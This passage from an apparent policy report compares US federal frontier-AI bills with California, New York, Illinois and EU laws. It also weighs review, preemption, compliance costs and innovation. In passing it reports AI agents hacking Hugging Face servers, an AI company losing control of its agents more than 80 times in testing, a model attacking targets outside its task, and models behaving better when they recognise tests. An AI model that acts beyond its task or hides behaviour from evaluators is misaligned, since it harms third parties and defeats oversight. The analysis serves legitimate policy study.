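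The Mythos case understates the value of compulsory review because Anthropic had already decided to withhold the model. If a less careful company had built the same model and planned to sell it to everyone, the order would achieve nothing unless that company volunteered. Gottheimer's bill would hold the model back for at least as long as the review took, and probably require restrictions afterwards. Under the FRONTIER Act, the sale could go ahead unless a verifier or an official warned of a danger in time. If the warning came late, the company could still withdraw a hosted model, but it couldn't recall weights it had already published.

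Neither bill is clearly better, because advance review suits open-weight models, while continuous inspection suits hosted models and the risk of accidents during development. The NSA would have few enough open-weight models to examine properly if the rule applied only to those substantially more dangerous than the models already available.

### What reviewers can miss

Gottheimer says that private testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He is probably right about clearances. But the government may lack capacity too, which is presumably why his bill lets a developer go ahead when the NSA misses its deadline. That clause protects companies from indefinite delays, but it also means that if the agency is overworked, models can go ahead before it has finished reviewing them.

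The NSA's workload would depend on what counts as a substantial change. If six companies each submitted four models a year, the NSA would have about two reviews under way at any time, or four if every review took 60 days. If each company also submitted an update every month, there would be 96 submissions a year and between 8 and 16 reviews under way. Each review needs people who are good at both AI and hacking, and the companies pay such people far more than the government does.

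The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write the rules, and developers would then have up to a year to comply after the first suitable verifier got its licence. Even if licensing were immediate, the requirement might not take effect until about 18 months after the bill became law. At the pace AISI estimated in February, the length of hacking task that models can do reliably would grow about 14-fold in that time.

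Daniel King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, argues for licensed verifiers because they can update their methods, whereas a technical standard written into law would soon be out of date. This is a strong argument in a field that moves so fast. The danger is that the developer chooses its verifier and presumably pays it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks likewise chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

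The bill partly guards against this by requiring rules on conflicts of interest, and a verifier can lose its licence if models it approved turn out not to be safe enough. But the bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless victims can prove wilful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable, because a small firm couldn't pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might refuse the work. But protecting verifiers that are merely careless goes too far, since it removes most of their financial reason to be thorough.

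Even a thorough and honest review can be wrong. AISI's April tests of Mythos were out of date by May, when a newer version of the model got through the simulated industrial control system that had stopped the first version.

Rare behaviour is even harder to catch. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of runs, 100 test runs have a 63% chance of showing it at least once. If it does so in 0.1% of runs, the chance falls to about 10%, but customers who ran the model a million times would see the behaviour about a thousand times. Models can also recognise that they are being tested, as Anthropic reported of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and may behave better than they otherwise would.

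Passing a review shows only that the testers found nothing serious in the time they had. If people treat it as proof of safety, a company might relax its monitoring, or a court might accept the review as evidence of reasonable care. Congress could reduce the second danger by stating that a completed review is no defence against a lawsuit.

### Secrecy, and the NSA's other job

Developers can't train their models to pass a secret benchmark, and publishing a test of the most dangerous hacking skills could help attackers. IAPS welcomed the order's classified benchmarks as part of a more systematic approach. But developers can't plan for a threshold they don't know, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are too strict, too lenient or biased toward companies they like.

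Britain shows that more openness is possible. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with its hacking filters off and published the results. In 29.2% of runs in a simulation, Astra attacked targets outside its task without being asked, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI published the results more than three weeks after the launch, too late for early customers, but the public still learned far more than it would have from a classified test.

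The NSA has a more specific conflict of interest. It breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so a zero-day is useful to it until someone fixes the flaw. Both the order and Gottheimer's bill would give the agency a powerful tool for finding zero-days before most defenders had the same tool. The United States already has a process for deciding whether to disclose flaws its agencies discover, but the deliberations are secret. A review law should require the NSA to report any flaw it finds during a review to the software's maker or the clearinghouse, and let a civilian agency such as CISA check that it does.

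CISA would need more staff for this. Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for the agency in November, an increase of only $77 million, though they set aside more than $60 million to fill critical posts.

### State laws and the November rewrite

The FRONTIER Act could fail over preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. The July text bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: telling the public about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply their ordinary laws.

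An earlier draft, from June, would have limited preemption to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Critics were still attacking the three-year clause in December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel at which Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, complained that "three years is a lifetime in AI". But the July text has no time limit, so on this point it is worse for the states than the draft he was criticising.

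The bill also doesn't delay preemption, though it gives developers a year to publish their safety frameworks and longer to hire verifiers. State laws could therefore lose their force before the federal duties replaced them. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but asked Congress to fix this gap, according to Capitol Releases. Congress could easily do so by having each state duty lapse only when the matching federal one takes effect.

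On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a rewrite that would preempt weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Her office had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require more incident reports, along with disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build better AI. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

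Industry wants a single set of national AI rules, and Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, says that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses. This is a weak argument against state laws on frontier models, because hardly any small business trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, though it may be true of laws on chatbots or age checks. CCIA also estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

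A federal floor also has problems, because someone has to decide which law is more protective when, for example, a state demands faster incident reports but weaker audits. If courts decide, companies may wait years for an answer. Congress would avoid most of the duplication if it let states add duties but required them to accept the federal report and audit as part of their own paperwork.

The president has tried to override state AI laws without Congress, through a December 2025 order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He is right that an executive order can't repeal a state law, but a lawsuit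 can still discourage a state from enforcing it.

### The votes in the new Congress

By early December, both bills were with House committees and neither had passed either house. Any bill that doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 must be reintroduced. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists 11 co-sponsors from both parties for the FRONTIER Act. It also lists several rival bills, including one from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

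In the new Congress, Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. House Democrats can pass a bill without Republican votes. In the Senate, opponents can filibuster a bill, which keeps debate going until 60 senators vote to end it, so Democrats need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. If everyone voted and every Democrat was in favour, Democrats would still need 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

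Trump opens his order by refusing to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and his officials have opposed even a Republican safety bill. In February they told Utah's Senate leader that Fiefia's proposal was "unfixable", and it did not pass, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Trump seems likely to veto a compulsory NSA review, which his order expressly avoids.

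The FRONTIER Act has better prospects, because preemption gives the White House and the industry something they want in return. Trahan's rewrite removes much of that incentive and may lose Obernolte's support, which would help win over Republican senators. But Republicans are divided on preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, and Fiefia won his party's primary for a state Senate seat with 69.5% of the vote after the White House opposed his bill. A version that overrides state laws only where federal duties are equally strong, and only once those duties apply, probably has the best chance of winning four Republican votes. It would still need the president's signature or many more Republican votes to override a veto.

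## State and European laws for frontier developers, and their cost to innovation

While Congress debates, the binding rules for frontier developers come from three American states and the European Union. Some of these rules already apply, so they are the best test so far of the fifth premise, that the gain from a rule exceeds its cost.

### What the four laws require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for and address catastrophic risks. The law doesn't specify which safeguards the framework must contain. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the framework must also cover the risks of using models inside the company, and that developers may redact trade secrets and security details.

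*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease that dilemma by producing evidence for later laws.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the three state laws very similar except for the audits that Illinois requires. The European Union's AI Act was written separately and gives officials more power.

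| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Essentially the same | Essentially the same | Developers on the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations whatever their revenue |
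| What they must do | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish risk assessments at release, report incidents | Much the same, overseen by a new state office | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit | Document the model and respect copyright; above the threshold, also test it, reduce its risks, secure it and report incidents |
| Dangers that count | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through weapons help, autonomous crime or loss of control | Essentially the same | Essentially the same | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society |
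| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days under the EU's code of practice |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Fines that rise for repeat violations | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcement so far | No public penalty | Not yet in force | Not yet in force | No public fine |

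The state and European laws differ most in who can check the developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that California requires developers to disclose information to the public, whereas the EU requires them to disclose it to regulators. Public disclosure lets anyone catch a company breaking its commitments, but only on the matters the company chose to write about. European officials can demand documents, test a model and, if necessary, order the company to restrict or withdraw it. No state agency has comparable powers under these three laws.

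Illinois's law comes closest to independent checking. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, it bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it requires the developer to publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report. But the developer presumably still chooses and pays the auditor, so the problem with credit rating agencies could recur.

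Europe's maximum penalties are also much larger than the states'. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe, but at most $1 million, or 0.002% of that revenue, for one violation in California. Earlier versions of both state laws had higher maximums. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's was originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the final amounts. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly shows that SB 53 also started with a $10 million maximum.

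### California's first year of enforcement

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53 in February 2026. It said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with High hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards applied only when a model combined this ability with long-range autonomy. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but announced no action.

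A law that holds companies to their own promises works poorly when those promises are vague, and companies can also change them. SB 53 lets a developer rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change, so it apparently did nothing to stop Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause less than two months after the law took effect.

The Hugging Face intrusion exposed a worse gap. California said the break-in didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). While drafting the law, legislators narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, and under the final text a loss of control generally has to kill or injure someone. Agents that take over another company's servers without hurting anyone therefore don't count. The EU law might not have done much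 better, because it exempts research and testing on models that aren't yet on the market.

In November, California sued OpenAI anyway. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's much older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It says OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of refusing to provide details. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified.

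The complaint's allegations are unproven. For example, it says OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's technical report says an internal alert led its own staff to the evidence.

Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, OpenAI would owe only $200,000 for 80 of them. The court could instead count misled customers, which would make the total far larger. It could also order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which would probably matter more than the money.

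Opponents of special AI laws can fairly point out that California did not need one to sue a frontier developer. But the state is still trying to get information that a better reporting rule would have given it within days. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) roughly predicted this situation. It warned that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

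### The innovation objection

Critics mainly complain that the laws prevent some products from being developed. Lawmakers are unlikely to hear about this loss, because patients don't know which medicines they would have had, and companies that were never founded have no one to testify for them. The harm that AI laws are meant to prevent is also mostly hypothetical, so critics think lawmakers are accepting a certain loss for a benefit that may not follow.

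Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), they argue that many state AI bills require complex, costly procedures that burden the rest of the country far more than they benefit the state. Much of this burden is a fixed cost. A firm with 50 employees needs nearly the same legal advice as one with 5,000 but has much less revenue to pay for it, so such rules protect the biggest companies from competition.

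Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, made the most extreme version of the argument about medicine in 2023. He wrote that people would die if AI were slowed down, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". The same reasoning applies to delays in giving defenders better tools.

Critics also expect the rules to multiply and go out of date. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* describes AI mandates spreading from state to state, with New York following California on frontier models. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made the second argument in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. He said a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

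Another risk is regulatory capture, where companies get the rules written to suit themselves. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue it. Fortune's *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) argues that China benefits if regulation slows American companies.

Meta made a similar complaint about Europe in July 2025, when it refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code would throttle the development of frontier AI there. Around the same time, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to suspend parts of its AI law for two years.

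These objections reinforce each other. Fixed costs reduce the number of start-ups, so a few large companies shape the next round of rules, and customers have fewer alternatives if those companies become slow or expensive.

### What compliance costs

No government seems to have published an estimate of what these duties cost a frontier developer. The European Commission assessed the costs of its AI law in 2021, before negotiators added the duties for general-purpose models.

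The cost figures that critics quote are mostly about other laws. The Fortune article says that compliance adds about 17% to the cost of an AI system, but that figure seems to come from a 2021 study for the Commission, which concerned high-risk uses such as hiring software at firms with no existing quality controls. The article also says that California's privacy and cybersecurity rules cost a small business nearly $16,000 a year, a figure unrelated to frontier models.

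In 2025, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute made one of the few estimates of the work needed to comply with any of the four laws. He asked several language models to act as compliance officers and estimate how long complying with an early version of the RAISE Act would take. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, roughly the work of one full-time employee. The method is weak because the models had no experience of complying with such a law, and the estimate doesn't cover Illinois's audits.

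Suppose a developer needs the full 2,810 hours at $200 an hour, or about $560,000, and spends another $1.44 million on outside testing and audits, for a total of $2 million a year. The hourly rate and the cost of testing and audits are invented.

- For a firm at the $500 million threshold, $2 million is 0.4% of revenue.
- For a start-up with revenue of $5 million, which would have the same duties if lawmakers removed the revenue threshold, it is 40%.

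Paying the second figure would ruin most companies, but a start-up would have these duties only if it had also trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 70 million hours to do that, and at $2 an hour the computing would cost roughly $140 million. Compliance would add less than 1.5% to that bill. Newer chips would lower the cost of training, but any company that can afford it has wealthy investors. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had raised $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product.

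The revenue threshold mostly spares well-funded laboratories. The computing threshold protects ordinary start-ups, so lawmakers should be very careful about lowering it. California also counts affiliates' revenue toward the revenue threshold. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that affiliates could include major investors, so a young company with one rich backer might be a "large" developer in its first year.

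Size thresholds therefore answer the fixed-cost objection to the state laws. They answer it less well in Europe, where the computing threshold is ten times lower and there is no revenue threshold. A company such as Mistral can be subject to the full European duties while it is still much smaller than its American rivals.

The example also shows that California's fines may be too small. A developer that cared only about money would rather pay a $1 million penalty than spend $2 million on compliance, even if it were certain to get caught, unless the state could prove several violations. Reputation and the threat of other lawsuits probably matter more than the fines at the moment.

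### The lesson of Europe's privacy law

The best evidence that regulation can damage innovation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In a 2018 working paper, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in European and American technology companies before and after that date. They found that the number of weekly deals in the EU had fallen by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal by 39.6%.

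Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They found that GDPR led about a third of the apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the apps that left had few users, but nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed, so halving their number also removes some future successes. They estimated that the drop in new apps would eventually reduce the benefit users got from apps by about a third.

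These effects are large and suggest that a well-meant law can do a lot of harm, but both studies have limits. The first compares Europe with the United States, so an American boom could explain part of the gap, and it covers only the short run. The second relies heavily on timing, because the Play Store is worldwide and there was no obvious group of unaffected apps to compare them with.

There are better reasons to doubt that frontier AI laws would do the same. GDPR applies to nearly every business that handles Europeans' personal data, including one-person app developers, and it made advertising based on that data, a common source of income, riskier. SB 53's main duties apply to perhaps half a dozen companies and don't restrict what they sell. The EU's AI law is more like GDPR because it also has rules for the many businesses that use AI in hiring, lending or medicine. Those rules are separate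 from its duties for general-purpose models, but an investor deciding whether to fund a European start-up will consider both.

California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, with SB 53 in force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Half of that money was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The article's comparison with other states is unreliable, because it describes California's total as about 90% of all American venture capital and also as three times that of every other state combined, which would be only 75%. Investment might have been even higher without the law, but any deterrent effect on investors must have been small compared with their enthusiasm for AI.

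### Delays, conflicting rules and outdated thresholds

For a large developer, delay would cost far more than paperwork. A firm with $500 million in revenue could lose about $42 million if it had to stop selling for a month, 21 times the compliance cost in the example. But none of the three state laws makes a developer wait for approval, so once it has published the required assessments, it can release the model the same day.

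That largely answers the argument about medicines and defensive tools, at least for these laws. The filters that frustrated biologists in 2026 were Anthropic's own, and Anthropic also decided by itself who could use Mythos. A law could still make companies more cautious, because a filter that a company mentions in its framework becomes a legal commitment. The argument is harder to answer in Europe, where officials can order a model off the market. Meta withheld some models from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation, though that dispute was largely about privacy law.

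The complaint about conflicting rules is much weaker for frontier models than for other AI. The Fortune article's example is a hiring tool that has to satisfy separate rules in California, Colorado and New York City. That is a real nuisance, even though the Consumer Federation of America (2025) calls the patchwork a myth. The federation counts "only" 219 AI bills that became law in 2025, but that is still a lot for a small company's lawyer to read.

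Few of those laws are about frontier models, however, and the three that are contain provisions copied from one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three as "substantially harmonized" and in effect a national standard. The deadlines for reporting incidents differ, but a company can meet all of the states' general deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. It still has to report to several agencies, so a single federal form would save some work. The laws could also diverge in the future, because New York's new office can write its own rules and other states have their own bills.

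The criticism that the rules will go out of date is more convincing. A computing threshold doesn't cover the small biology models discussed earlier, and it will exclude more general-purpose models as training becomes more efficient. SB 53's duties should stay relevant for longer because they don't prescribe particular tests. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for leaving room to experiment, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. Both organisations usually favour free markets, so their approval suggests that much of the concern about innovation applies to stricter laws than SB 53. However, this flexibility also allows a company to write itself an undemanding framework.

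### Capture by large developers

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models in training for attempts to get past other organisations' security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This is better described as a change of emphasis than as a reversal, which is what Engadget called it, because OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom asked for harmonised rules and didn't mention SB 53 by name, as Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* explains. Engadget also said OpenAI had opposed the bill in 2024, but SB 53 didn't exist then.

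Support from large companies could be a sign of regulatory capture, or the companies could think the rule is sensible, so their support doesn't make it a bad rule. A company that wanted to keep out start-ups would ask lawmakers to cover them, but these laws exempt start-ups from the main duties. The rule is more likely to hurt a mid-sized laboratory just above the $500 million threshold, which would have to build monitoring that OpenAI, after its accident, is already paying for. Still, the monitoring that OpenAI proposes might have caught the Hugging Face intrusion sooner, although it wouldn't by itself make companies report such incidents to the state.

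Capture can also make rules too weak, which fits the history of these laws better. Between the first drafts and the final texts, the maximum fines fell by 90% in both California and New York, and California limited which incidents companies have to report. This doesn't prove that companies were responsible, because lawmakers may have been persuaded that the drafts were too harsh. But all these changes benefited the companies, and none kept a competitor out.

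Expertise is another route to influence. Since working on the Carnegie report about implementing SB 53, one of its authors has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another author has joined the California office that receives incident reports. These moves are not improper, and a state that refused to hire anyone with industry contacts would have trouble finding experts. But they are a reason to publish as much as possible about how officials apply the law.

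### Competition with China

The argument about China holds only if the laws slow American developers enough to matter. The laws cost the smallest company with the full duties 0.4% of its revenue, and the leaders a much smaller share, which is too little to have that effect. Access to advanced chips makes a far bigger difference. Since 2023, China has also required companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer many kinds of chatbot to the public, so American firms aren't competing with an unregulated industry.

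On paper, the state laws also apply to foreign companies. The RAISE Act covers frontier models that anyone develops, deploys or operates in New York, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance. In practice, New York would struggle to fine a company whose staff and assets are all in China, and such a company can release an open-weight model without a local office. American developers will therefore have some duties that Chinese rivals can ignore. The objection would be much more serious if a law stopped American companies from training models or delayed sales by months, as some proposals in Congress would.

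### Trust and the cost of a disaster

Supporters of regulation often reply that sensible rules help the industry grow because people won't use AI unless they trust it, but the evidence for this is mixed. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 70% said AI needed regulation, and only 46% were willing to trust it. But 66% already used it regularly, so evidently many people use AI without trusting it. Trust may matter more to hospitals and banks, which are accountable for the tools they choose, and an independent audit could save each of them from doing its own. This benefit is modest, and so far only Illinois has required such an audit.

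The stronger reply is that a disaster would cost the industry far more than these laws do. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan took all its nuclear reactors offline by May 2012, and Germany decided to close its own, although nothing had gone wrong at the German plants. Careful AI companies could face similar shutdowns after a disaster caused by another company.

Suppose that five developers each spend $2 million a year on compliance, and that a disaster would lead governments to halt an industry with $100 billion in annual revenue for six months, costing the companies $50 billion in sales. Even ignoring the harm to victims, the laws would be worth their $10 million a year if they reduced the yearly chance of such a disaster by just 0.02 percentage points. These numbers are invented too, but the halt would cost so much more than compliance that the conclusion holds even if they change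 a lot.

The companies have some reason to take this precaution without a law. But each developer pays for its own safeguards and shares the benefit with its competitors, so each will spend less than would be best for the industry as a whole.

This reply still depends on the laws preventing harm, but a published framework doesn't confine an agent or stop a thief from copying a model's weights. In its first year, SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to tell the state about the Hugging Face intrusion. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that annual audits, the first independent check that any of these states requires, don't begin until 2028. In the meantime, requiring developers to report near misses would cost little, since OpenAI has evidently counted more than 80.
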